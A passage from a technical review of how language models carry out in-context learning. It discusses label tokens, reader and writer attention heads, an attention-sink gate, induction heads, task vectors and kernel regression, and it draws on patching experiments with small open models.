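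So a mislabeled complaint still leaves a trace of a complaint at its label, and the copying step does not filter out mistakes. Cho and colleagues suggest that a wrong label interferes with the features of the sentence, and that this makes in-context learning robust to label noise. That is plausible, but their evidence is the accuracy of the classifiers, and they didn't change the interference and observe the effect on the model's answers.

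Cho and colleagues tested the merging step by cutting connections, and it mattered less than expected. Llama 3 8B scored 68.6% with four demonstrations. Cutting every connection from the colon to its label token lowered this by only 3.4 points, compared with 0.2 for random cuts of the same size. They conclude that other routes run in parallel. One likely route is direct attention from the label token to the words of the sentence, which this cut leaves intact.

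Cutting the connections from the demonstrations' text to the colons lowered the model's score by 30.6 points. Removing the demonstrations entirely lowered it by only 17.9 points, so the cut must do some damage beyond withholding information.

### A value and a key

An attention head computes its key and value vectors from the same residual stream but with two different learned matrices, so it can extract two different facts from one label token. According to Gao and Gao, the value contains the identity of the label and the key contains the class of the sentence before it. The "bar" after the ticket complaint thus has "complaint" in its key and "bar" in its value. When the query is a complaint, reader heads can find the matching keys and copy their values.

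Gao and Gao separated the two with a pair of experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base. They first swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout prompts with twelve demonstrations, leaving the sentences unchanged. This reverses the correct answer, and the margin for the original answer fell by 7.18 nats. They then copied only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 from the swapped prompt into the original one, which reproduced 86% of the effect. In the eight heads whose attention was most concentrated on the matching labels, copying the values lowered the margin by 2.16 nats, while copying the keys raised it by 0.56 nats.

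The restriction to certain layers and to values is essential. Copying both keys and values in every layer reproduces the full 7.18 nats, but an argument that goes through the layers one by one shows why any transformer must give this result:

1. Outside the label tokens, both prompts contain the same words, so every other position starts with the same vector.
2. In the first layer, each of these positions combines its own vector with keys and values from itself and earlier positions. The patch has replaced those at the label tokens with the ones from the exchanged prompt, and the rest already agree.
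3. Each position outside the label tokens therefore leaves the first layer with exactly the vector it would have in the exchanged prompt.
4. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, up to the position that gives the answer.

The full patch therefore checks only that the patching code works.

The second experiment was their sentence swap, which puts "foo", for example, after a complaint instead of a compliment. On prompts with six demonstrations, the swap changed the margin by −2.87 nats. Copying the label tokens' keys and values in layers 21 to 29 reproduced −2.35 nats of that change. The label token is the same word in both prompts, so this part of the effect must come from information the token took in from the sentence. The control with a same-class sentence gave only +0.08 nats, so that information is the sentence's class.

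The figure of −2.35 is weaker evidence that the class is stored in the keys than it appears. Gao and Gao attribute it to the keys alone in their text, but list it under keys and values together in their results table. The clean separation of keys from values comes from the eight sharpest heads, where the keys moved the margin by −0.55 nats and the values by +0.10. The direction is clear, but those keys account for only about a fifth of the total effect.

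The experiment also allows a rough check of whether demonstrations have equal weight. If six demonstrations contributed equally and their effects added up, reversing one would lower the margin by a third. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average margin with six demonstrations was 0.40 nats, so the expected drop is about 0.13, but the measured drop was 0.23. A single contradictory demonstration seems to lower the margin by more than its equal share, although comparing two averages can't establish why.

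### How the class gets there

About twenty attention heads in layers 10 to 23, which Gao and Gao call writer heads, carry the information to the label token. Each head attends from the label token to the words of that label's sentence and adds information about the class to the token's residual stream. Cho and colleagues' cut would have left this direct route open.

No writer head is essential. The top twenty account for 64% to 92% of the effect, but none accounts for more than 5%, and knocking out six of them did no more damage than knocking out six random heads from the same layers. With two classes, the heads write along a single direction in the residual stream, which is the same for both labels, so one number is enough to distinguish a complaint from a compliment.

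The writing also works better when it is spread over several layers. In SmolLM3-3B, another small open model, Gao and Gao added the class direction to the label tokens by hand. Adding a fixed amount at layer 16 raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while dividing the same amount among layers 12, 14, 16 and 18 raised it by 0.56. Doubling the amount reduced the single-layer gain to 0.20 nats and increased the four-layer gain to 0.69. They interpret this to mean that each layer reshapes what the previous ones have written.

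Information about some classes never reaches the label token. The models didn't learn rules based on word parity (odd or even), the third letter of a word or properties of digits, however many demonstrations they were given. Gao and Gao couldn't linearly read these classes from the arrow before the answer at any layer, whereas a sentence's language was readable by layer 8, and its topic and sentiment by layer 13. This is only a correlation between readability and learning, but a causal link is plausible. If the stored keys don't distinguish odd from even, extra demonstrations of the rule add no usable evidence.

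On prompts about parity, Gao and Gao supplied the missing class information by adding a class direction to the query and to the label tokens of the demonstrations that matched it. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, but adding the direction to only the query or only the label tokens had little effect. The later parts of the mechanism can therefore use a class that the model failed to encode. The model still had not learned parity, because the intervention itself marked which demonstrations matched the query.

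### When earlier examples change later ones

The causal mask lets the model use earlier demonstrations when it processes a later one. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the model does this or stores each demonstration separately, as it has seemed to so far.

They worked mainly with Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, on five tasks where the answer is a word, often a new one for each input. In Country-Capital, for example, a demonstration pairs a country with its capital. To cut the connection from one position to another, they replaced the keys and values that the second position received from the first with ones from a prompt of random words that had the same separators and number of tokens. They did this in every layer and head at once, then checked whether the model still gave the right answer.

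In the isolated condition, information could flow only from each input to its own output word, from the output words to the final separator, and from the query to that separator. Each demonstration could therefore contribute to the answer without influencing how the model represented the others. The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations. For the last column, Bakalova and colleagues restored some links between demonstrations, usually from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output.

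| Task | Full model | Demonstrations isolated | Selected links restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | none needed |
| Present-Past | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person-Sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalization | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country-Capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

With only 100 test items per task, differences of a few points mean little, but the losses on the last two tasks are far too large to be noise. They persist to some extent in larger models. In Gemma-2 27B, isolating the demonstrations lowered accuracy on Capitalization from 100% to 34%, but accuracy on Country-Capital fell only from 89% to 80%.

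These links carry information about what kind of word belongs in each place, and sometimes about the rule itself, but not about particular words. On Country-Capital, Bakalova and colleagues could substitute different earlier examples without harm, as long as the inputs were still countries and the outputs still came from the right set.

In the Person-Sport task, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy even when the information flowing from the demonstrations to the answer came from athletes paired with the wrong sports. The demonstrations only had to indicate that the answer should be a sport, because the model had already learned in training which sport each athlete plays. At least on tasks of this kind, this mechanism could explain the small effect of random labels that Min and colleagues reported in 2022.

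Demonstrations depended more on each other when some of them were ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is also "put", so the pair fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". Bakalova and colleagues built Present-Past prompts in which seven of ten demonstrations were ambiguous. The full model still scored 95%, but with the demonstrations isolated it scored 56%, mostly because it copied the query. Restoring a wide set of links raised the score to about 90%.

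Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the ambiguous demonstrations take on the past-tense rule from their neighbours, or the clear ones become more influential because of the ambiguity around them. They replaced the information that one group sent to the final position with information from a different prompt. Replacing it for the seven ambiguous demonstrations made no significant difference. Replacing it for the three clear ones, using a prompt in which all ten were clear, lowered accuracy from 90% to 46%. In this test, information from clear demonstrations was more useful when the model had processed them among ambiguous neighbours than among other clear ones.

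### Consequences for the additive baseline

In the additive baseline, a demonstration's contribution depends only on the demonstration itself. These results call for a more general form:

$$\text{log-odds}=\text{prior}+\sum_i c_i(d_1,\dots,d_i)$$

Here *d<sub>i</sub>* is demonstration *i*, and its contribution *c<sub>i</sub>* depends on that demonstration and all the ones before it. Even if the model treats every label token the same way and adds up the contributions at the end, order invariance would fail, because shuffling can change which demonstrations come before a given one, and so the model may store it differently.

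This also complicates the removal test. Removing the first of eight demonstrations can change the stored vectors of the other seven, while removing the last takes away only its own contribution and leaves those vectors unchanged. The measured weight of an early demonstration therefore includes its influence on later ones, so two demonstrations could have the same direct effect on the answer but different measured weights.

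Under the additive baseline, the pair "put, put" is no evidence for either rule, because copying and forming the past tense predict it equally well. A pair like "walk, walked" rules out copying. A learner that computed this evidence correctly wouldn't need links between demonstrations. Gemma-2 2B seems to store an isolated ambiguous pair as an instance of copying, and the links help correct that error.

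In-context examples contribute more independently on some tasks than on others. The isolated model lost little on Copying and ordinary Present-Past prompts. Chang and Jia's regressions, which allowed some interaction between examples, fitted short classification prompts well.

When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys of the output words with keys from other examples of the same task, accuracy hardly changed. On Country-Capital with ten demonstrations, it went from 80% to 81%. This seems to contradict Gao and Gao, but the two findings are compatible if models use the keys for selection only when the task requires it. Every demonstration of Country-Capital illustrates the same rule, so the model doesn't need to select some and ignore others. In sentence classification, it has to distinguish the demonstrations that share the query's class from those that don't. The replacement is also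 closer to Gao and Gao's control, in which another sentence of the same class made almost no difference.

### Information outside the label tokens

Label tokens may not be the only place where the model stores an example. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, divided an example's other tokens into three types. Template tokens are fixed parts of the format, such as "Article:" and "Answer:". Stop words are punctuation marks and common function words, and content tokens are the rest of the input text. The model processed the whole prompt, but the query could attend only to the instruction, the label tokens and some of these three types.

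The table gives average accuracy without demonstrations and the change, in percentage points, when the query could attend to the demonstrations' labels and one other type of token.

| Model | No demonstrations | Content | Stop words | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.0% | +1.9 | +23.4 | +31.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.3% | −14.1 | +9.6 | +18.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5% | −10.0 | +18.4 | +19.7 |
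| Llama 33B | 54.6% | −6.7 | +17.7 | +24.6 |

Content words, which carry most of the meaning, were the least useful to attend to directly, but they still mattered indirectly. When Bai and colleagues deleted them from the prompt, accuracy was 5.5 to 17.9 points lower than when they were present but hidden from the query. Other tokens must therefore have absorbed some of their information before the query was processed. Since the label tokens remained visible throughout, this comparison can't show how much of that information was in the template and stop words.

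With content tokens, Llama 2 7B scored 0.9% on AG News, where guessing among the four topics would give 25%. A model that only lacked information about the task would do about as well as guessing, so Llama 2 7B was probably not producing valid labels. Template tokens may help partly by indicating that an answer comes next.

The experiments on Gemma-2 support the same conclusion. When Bakalova and colleagues cut all connections through separators except the final one, accuracy stayed between 85% and 93% on the five tasks with ten demonstrations. They replaced the separators' information with that of another prompt in the same format, which preserved the cue for an answer, whereas Bai and colleagues removed that cue along with everything else. Separators mattered more on the ambiguous verbs, where cutting them lowered accuracy from 95% to 85%. Cho and colleagues found that the colon before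 a label holds the best encoding of the sentence, which also makes it likely that template tokens carry some information about the task itself. How much a model relies on this information seems to depend on whether the label tokens already provide what the task requires.

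## How the query collects the stored labels

When the model reaches the end of the prompt, each label token holds a label and the class of the sentence before it. Gao and Gao found that about ninety attention heads in the upper layers use a kind of lookup to retrieve the right label for the arrow after "Nobody answered the phone all week". These reader heads attend from the final arrow to the label tokens, most strongly to those whose stored class matches the query's, and copy their labels into the arrow's residual stream. In Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 36 layers, they are mainly in layers 21 to 29.

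The lookup also needs the class of the query. When Gao and Gao replaced the query with a sentence of the other class, the margin fell by 1.33 nats on prompts with twelve demonstrations. Copying the attention outputs at the arrow in layers 21 to 29 from the changed prompt into the original reproduced 1.10 nats of the drop. Two heads in layers 22 and 23, just below most of the readers, reproduced 0.53 nats alone, while random pairs of heads from the same layers stayed below 0.05. These two heads write the query's class into the arrow. In SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, more heads do this.

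The vector that the two heads write is nearly orthogonal to the one that marks a sentence's class at the label tokens (their cosine is 0.07). A head can still match them because it multiplies them by different learned matrices before comparing them. About 64% of what the two heads write lies in the directions that the readers use for this comparison, compared with 4% for the same number of random directions.

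### A formula for the readers' attention

A reader head spreads its attention with the ordinary softmax, so a short formula should describe how much of it reaches the matching labels. Suppose that all matching label tokens get the same match score *L* and all non-matching ones get a score of zero. Grouping the terms of the softmax by type then gives

$$m=\frac{A}{A+(N-n_m)+e^{L_{\text{sink}}}+n_{\text{rest}}},\qquad A=n_m e^{L}$$

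Here *m* is the share of the head's attention that goes to matching labels, and *A* is what those labels together contribute to the softmax's sum. *N* is the number of demonstrations, and *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number whose class matches the query's. A matching label gets *e<sup>L</sup>* times as much attention as a non-matching one. *L*<sub>sink</sub> is the score of the prompt's first position, and *n*<sub>rest</sub> is the combined contribution of all other positions, such as the words of the sentences.

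To see how the formula behaves, take some illustrative values, which don't come from any measured head: *e<sup>L</sup>* = 7.4, *N* = 12 and *n*<sub>rest</sub> + *e*<sup>*L*<sub>sink</sub></sup> = 20. With six matching demonstrations,

$$m=\frac{6\times7.4}{6\times7.4+6+20}=\frac{44.4}{70.4}\approx0.63$$

With two matching examples, the share is 14.8/44.8, or about 0.33. Six matching examples get more attention in total than two, but each gets less, about 0.11 instead of 0.17. Even in this simple model, the weight of one example depends on how many other examples of its class are in the prompt.

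Gao and Gao fitted the constants separately for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two, three, four or six classes, so between two and six demonstrations matched the query. They could determine only two constants per head, because *n*<sub>rest</sub> and *e*<sup>*L*<sub>sink</sub></sup> appear in the formula only as a sum. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama.

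That tolerance is meaningful for the sharpest readers, which put 0.6 to 0.8 of their attention on matching labels in two-class prompts. A diffuse reader puts only a few hundredths there, so a prediction of zero would also pass. A better test applied the same constants to prompts with one demonstration per class, which had not been used to fit them. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. The sharp readers were close to the prediction, while the diffuse ones fell below it.

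### A nearly fixed share of attention

The formula failed on longer prompts. With eighteen demonstrations, the median error rose to 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, about twice the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set in advance. The formula predicted too high a share for more than 90% of heads.

One reader in layer 29 placed 0.18 of its attention on matching labels when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine, so the average share per label fell from 0.030 to 0.021. The three additional examples barely increased the total attention on matching labels, and most of the attention they received came from the other six.

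The prediction may have failed partly because it kept *n*<sub>rest</sub> fixed. A prompt with eighteen demonstrations has 50% more words, so *n*<sub>rest</sub> should grow too. If every term in the denominator grew by half, the share in the illustration would stay at 0.63. But the first position is a single token however long the prompt is, so its share should shrink. Instead, the sharpest readers in Qwen gave it 0.34 to 0.36 of their attention at both lengths and for every number of matching labels. Gao and Gao don't have an explanation for this.

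When a head gives the labels a fixed total share of its attention, it averages them instead of adding them up. In the additive baseline, going from six agreeing examples to nine increases the evidence by half. A head that divides the same attention among nine labels instead of six copies almost the same thing into the residual stream. The examples within one prompt can still count equally, but the weight of each is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. This may be one reason why twelve agreeing demonstrations gave a margin of only 1.62 nats.

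Kossen and colleagues found that the probabilities of Falcon models kept improving as their prompts grew, which averaging alone can't explain. Longer prompts could help in other ways, such as by improving how the model encodes later demonstrations, and the two studies used different models.

### The attention sink and the gate

Attention weights sum to one, so a head that finds nothing useful must still attend to something. The readers attend to the first position in the prompt, which serves as an attention sink by absorbing the attention a head doesn't use elsewhere. In Qwen and SmolLM3, this position holds just the first word of the first sentence. When most of a reader's attention goes there, the reader copies almost nothing from the labels.

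A model needs this way to avoid copying because most text contains no demonstrations, and copying an earlier word after every arrow would usually be a mistake. Gao and Gao noticed that reading the stored labels depended on repetition. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class and 60% to 80% of the time with two.

Gao and Gao wrote pairs of four-demonstration prompts that differed only in the last two labels. One version used the labels "foo, bar, bar, foo" and the other used "foo, bar, vex, baz". In the version without repeats, one of the sharp readers put 0.91 of its attention on the sink. A single direction in the residual stream at the arrow distinguished the two versions perfectly on new pairs. This direction acts as a gate. When Gao and Gao added it to prompts without repeats, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching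 labels in three readers.

Such a change has a large effect in the formula. Suppose that two of four demonstrations match, *e<sup>L</sup>* is again 7.4, the sink contributes 200 units, and positions other than the labels and the sink contribute nothing. The matching labels then get 14.8/216.8, or 0.07, of the attention. Lowering the sink's score by 3.25 nats divides its contribution by about 26 and raises the matching labels' share to 0.60.

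The signal starts with sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 that attend from each label to earlier copies of the same token. Other heads, in layers 20 to 23, average over the label tokens and pass the result to the arrow. On the scale used to measure the gate, prompts with repeats scored about +18 and those without scored about −21. Knocking out the sixteen heads lowered the score for prompts with repeats to about zero, so roughly half of the signal comes from a source that Gao and Gao didn't find.

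The pairs of prompts don't completely isolate the effect of repetition. In the version without repeats, sentences of the same class have different labels, so there is also no consistent rule, and low confidence in any label would be appropriate. Repetition still seems to matter in its own right, because the model also did badly on prompts with one demonstration per class, which contain no inconsistency.

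Gao and Gao's experiments with a small transformer trained from scratch suggest why a gate develops. When the labels in the training prompts always followed a consistent rule, none of the six runs developed one. They then made the answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated, so that copying a label helped only after a repeat. Four of five runs learned this task, and all four developed a gate.

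The gate is stricter in Qwen than in Llama-3.2-3B. On prompts without repeats, Qwen produced a label 10% of the time and Llama 67%. The route through the sink accounts for only part of the gate's effect. In Qwen, removing the gate direction from the input that twenty readers use to form their query vectors undid only a quarter to a third of the gain.

Because of the gate, one demonstration can change how much all the others count. A second "bar" adds its own evidence and also makes the readers attend more to the labels already there. In a short prompt, removing that demonstration could therefore reduce the margin by much more than its own share.

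### Why many heads have to add up

In Qwen, no attention head wrote more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly. Gao and Gao express the limit on head *i* as

$$\text{contribution}_i\le m_i\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(i)}\Delta v\rVert\,\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is the head's attention to the labels, and Δ*v* is the difference between what is stored at the two labels. The matrix *W*<sub>*OV*</sub> turns that difference into the head's output, *w* is the direction that separates the two answers in the final step, and *ρ* is the size of the final residual stream. A head with weak output can't produce a large margin, even if it attends to the right labels. If no head adds more than 0.2 nats, a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads.

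Many heads, called readers here, collect the stored labels for the query. When the query's class changed, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the margin, and 46 accounted for 80%. The most important single reader accounted for only 0.09 nats, but knocking out 20 readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats. Knocking out 20 random heads from the same layers made no real difference.

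Only about a third of the readers' effect reaches the logits directly. On the same prompts, the heads in the readers' layers directly contributed just 0.14 nats of the 0.68-nat margin. Heads in the last six layers, which Gao and Gao call copiers, convert what the readers have collected into logits, as do the late feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately.

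Weak output explains why one head isn't enough, but not why there are ninety. If output strength were the only problem, amplifying a few readers should make the others unnecessary. Gao and Gao knocked out seventeen of twenty readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered about half of the loss, but multiplying it by eight made things worse. The other readers must therefore contribute information that these three lack.

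### How much of the margin the named heads keep

A stricter test is to keep only the heads with a known role and see whether the model still works. Gao and Gao kept 79 such heads, along with the late feed-forward blocks, and replaced every other head's output at the final arrow with its output from a different prompt that used the same pair of labels. The margin fell from 1.14 to 0.67 nats (59% of the original) with rare words as labels, and from 0.55 to 0.27 nats (49% of the original) with labels like "foo" and "bar". Keeping a random set of about the same size instead preserved 0.16 nats with rare words and nothing with the other labels.

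Adding 110 more heads, which they had found using ordinary words as labels, raised the margin to 2.40 and 1.44 nats, more than twice that of the intact model. They regard the mechanism as complete in the relevant layers, because the heads still left out are mostly brake heads, which work against the most recent label. The result shows that these 189 heads, about a sixth of the total, are enough to find the answer. But they aren't an accurate copy of the model, since they lack part of what normally keeps the margin down. The test also left the label tokens intact, so it covers only how the model reads stored labels.

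The main tests used two classes, short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations, in three base models of three to four billion parameters. Gao and Gao found readers and a gate in versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest reader's effect, as a share of the margin, fell from 22% in the smallest model to 15% in the largest, so bigger models seem to rely less on any single reader. These results don't show how a leading commercial model handles hundreds of long examples.

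Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide independent support in *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*. They worked mainly with Mistral-7B, a different open model, on film-review sentences, using sixteen demonstrations with arbitrary labels. To find the heads that apply the rule, they extracted the main directions of variation in the model's internal vectors and kept those that corresponded to words such as "negative" or "happily". They then shifted the input of one head at a time along one of these directions. About 5% of the heads noticeably affected the answer, and those heads attended mostly to labels that matched the query.

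Sun and colleagues then swapped the attention these heads gave to the two labels. Swapping it in twenty heads cut accuracy from 100% to 11%, while swapping attention between random pieces of text left accuracy at 99%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the swap made the model give the opposite label most of the time, rather than just depriving it of the information.

The effect was weaker in other models. Swapping the key heads left accuracy at 50% in Llama 3 8B, 41% in Llama 3 70B and 64% in Qwen2-72B. The largest models evidently can reach the answer in other ways, or the swap missed some of the heads that matter.

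### Induction heads

An older account does not depend on classes. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head as an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is another "A", the head attends to the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely to come next. They argued that such heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in both large and small models.

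A head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, and the induction head in the second layer attends to positions where that copy matches the current token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), a preprint, describes a version that compares several preceding tokens at once. Each additional match multiplies the attention by a constant factor, and the head combines the tokens that followed all the similar contexts into one set of probabilities. The better an old example matches, the more it counts, much as it does for the readers.

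Literal copying can't label the complaint about the phone, however. The current token is an arrow, and the earlier arrows precede "foo" as often as "bar". The words before the arrow don't help either, because no two lines have the same sentence. An ordinary induction head could narrow the prediction to the two labels, but the choice between them depends on what the sentences mean. Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match the class of a sentence instead of a token.

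### Task vectors and function vectors

In a rival account, the model first condenses the demonstrations into a summary of the task, then applies that summary to the query instead of retrieving the labels one by one.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this by separating the two steps. They ran the model on demonstrations followed by a dummy query and saved the vector at the final arrow after a middle layer. They then ran the model on a prompt with no demonstrations, only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the vector at that arrow, after the same layer, with the saved one. The saved vector couldn't contain the answer to the real query, because the model had computed it for a different query.

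The experiment covered 18 tasks, such as translating a word, giving its plural or naming a country's capital, and seven models of up to 30 billion parameters. The models kept about 80% to 90% of their usual accuracy with the vector, but reached only 10% to 20% without it.

The vector also overrode demonstrations of a different task. In one test, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of picking the last item in a list but inserted a vector for picking the first. The model picked the first item 78% of the time. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced "-ing" forms 95% of the time. The later layers evidently made little use of the demonstrations, although they could still attend to them.

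Function vectors are a similar idea, but Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built them from particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task and measured how much inserting this average helped the model recover the right answer. They then added together the averages that helped most to get the function vector. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), a preprint that looks for such heads by another method, summarizes the earlier work as showing that adding the vector to an unrelated prompt makes the model perform the task.

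### Which heads matter more

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

- The induction score is the attention a head gives to the right token when a random sequence repeats.
- The function-vector score is how much a head's average output for a task raises the probability of the correct answer in prompts with shuffled labels.

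The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads. The two groups did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But heads in one group tended to score well on the other measure too, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile. Removing induction heads could therefore hurt performance simply because some of them also carried function vectors.

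To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top heads of each kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, while disabling the function-vector heads lowered it considerably. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

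The result seems to contradict the 2022 claim about induction heads because the two studies measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score measures their effect on the right answer in few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks to select and test the heads, which prevents direct leakage but doesn't remove this difference.

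More importantly for the question of equal weights, the function-vector method would probably miss a reader head. On a balanced task with the labels "foo" and "bar", a reader head copies "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. Its average output over many prompts contains both labels equally, so inserting that average favours neither answer. A head could therefore be essential for looking up labels and still have a function-vector score near zero, so the finding that function-vector heads matter most is not evidence against reader heads.

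The two kinds of head seem to be related through training. In the Pythia models, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and strong function-vector heads only after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw none change in the other direction. Gao and Gao report that literal copying also came before more abstract skills in OLMo-2, another open family. Copying a repeated label came first and matching by class came last, and the one-billion-parameter version never learned to match by class.

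### Is a task vector one blended example?

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single demonstration that blends all the original ones. Their theory concerns simplified transformers without the softmax, trained on linear regression. There, the difference between consulting every example and using a blend is easy to write down. If *x<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>i</sub>* are the vectors for the input and label of demonstration *i*, and *x<sub>q</sub>* is the query, the two predictions are, up to a constant,

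$$\hat y_{\text{lookup}}=\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q),\qquad
\hat y_{\text{blend}}=\Big(\sum_i\beta_i y_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i\beta_i x_i\cdot x_q\Big)$$

In a lookup, each label counts in proportion to how well its input matches the query. In a blend, the weights *β<sub>i</sub>* are fixed before the query comes in, and the query can change only the size and sign of the result.

For every query, a blend outputs a multiple of the same label vector. The top answer depends only on whether that multiple is positive or negative, so a single blend can give at most two different answers. Two are enough for the example with complaints. If the complaints get positive weights and the compliments negative ones, the blended input is "complaint minus compliment" and the blended label is "bar minus foo". A complaint then gives "bar" and a compliment gives "foo", so success on a two-label task is compatible with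 either account.

A rule that turns A into B, B into C and C into A has three answers, and a single blended example cannot represent it. Dong and colleagues tested language models on one-to-one mappings that, according to their theory, no single blended example can represent, and report that task vectors failed on them. Inserting several vectors into prompts that still contained demonstrations improved results on a range of tasks.

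A real language model isn't linear, and it can produce many answers from one vector if it already knows the task. For example, "name the capital" is one instruction with about two hundred answers, all of which the model learned in training. The limit matters when the pairing of inputs and labels is new to the model. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026), a preprint, also finds that one fixed vector can't capture how the effect of demonstrations varies from query to query. It replaces the vector with a learned matrix that computes a different correction for each query.

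### Which tasks fit which account

The accounts compete less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different tasks. What a model has to get from the demonstrations decides which account fits:

| Task | What the prompt must supply | Account that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence that appeared before | The token that came next last time | Induction heads |
| Country to capital, singular to plural | Which known operation to perform | Task or function vector |
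| Complaint gives "bar", compliment gives "foo" | Which arbitrary label belongs to which class | Reader heads |
| Sentiment with "positive" and "negative" | The task, and to some extent the pairing | Probably a mixture |

The Person-Sport results of Bakalova and colleagues fit the second row, since a summary such as "answer with a sport" would have been enough. For arbitrary labels, the strongest evidence for a lookup is that the readers' attention moves to different labels when the query's class changes. A summary fixed before the query comes in could produce the same two answers, but it can't explain this shift in attention.

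The last row is a mixture because the label words have their own meanings. With words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, Gao and Gao found that about 2.7 to 2.9 nats of the margin followed the demonstrations and about 2.2 to 2.7 nats followed what the words mean. Reader and brake heads carried the part that followed the demonstrations, while the part that followed word meaning came from outside this mechanism.

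How much an example counts therefore depends on what the model has to get from the prompt. If the model only needs to recognise a familiar task, one clear demonstration may be enough, and the others add little whatever their labels are. If it has to look up an arbitrary label, examples of the query's own class matter most, and they share a limited amount of attention.

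## Similarity to the query and the influence of single examples

The formula for the readers' attention gives every matching label the same score, but real examples match a query to different degrees. Kernel regression, a standard statistical method, turns such differences into weights:

$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_i K(x_q,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i K(x_q,x_i)}$$

Here *x<sub>q</sub>* is the query, and *x<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>i</sub>* are the input and label of demonstration *i*. The kernel function *K* is large for similar inputs and small for different ones. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for "bar" and 0 for "foo", the prediction is the share of the total similarity that comes from demonstrations labeled "bar".

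Suppose the query is "Nobody answered the phone all week" and the prompt has three examples, with similarities chosen for illustration:

| Example | Label | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| They kept me on hold for an hour | bar | 0.8 |
| The best bread I have eaten in years | foo | 0.2 |
| Our guide was patient and funny | foo | 0.2 |

The prediction for "bar" is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.67, so "bar" wins. With equal weights it would be 0.33, and "foo" would win. One close example outweighs two distant ones with the other label whenever its similarity to the query is greater than theirs combined.

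How often that happens depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, *K* = *e*<sup>−*d*²/2*h*²</sup>, where *d* is the distance between two inputs and *h* is the bandwidth. Multiplying the bandwidth by 1.41 replaces each similarity with its square root, so the three values become 0.89, 0.45 and 0.45, and the vote is tied. Dividing the bandwidth by 1.41 squares each similarity, which raises the share for "bar" to 0.89.

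### When closeness deserves weight

Favouring close examples makes sense if similar inputs usually have the same label, but it makes the prediction depend on less data. With weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, three examples average out random errors only as well as two equally weighted ones. If one label in five is wrong and nearly all the weight is on the nearest example, the prediction will be wrong about one time in five, however many other examples there are.

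Weighting examples by similarity makes less sense if there are only two possible rules. In the additive baseline, a compliment with the label "foo" is evidence that complaints get "bar", so all three examples in the table support "bar", with a total of 4.16 nats. Kernel regression counts the two compliments against "bar", and has to if its weights, like attention weights, are never negative. A learner that knows the possible rules can therefore learn more from distant examples than kernel regression does.

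Kernel regression averages the labels instead of adding them up, like a reader head that gives a fixed share of its attention to the labels. Repeating each of the three examples ten times would therefore leave the prediction at 0.67. As with the baseline, the order of the examples has no effect on the prediction.

### Kernel regression inside a language model

An attention head computes something very similar, with *e*<sup>*q·k*/√*d*</sup> in place of the kernel and the value vectors in place of the labels. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, argued that language models use attention in this way to label a query.

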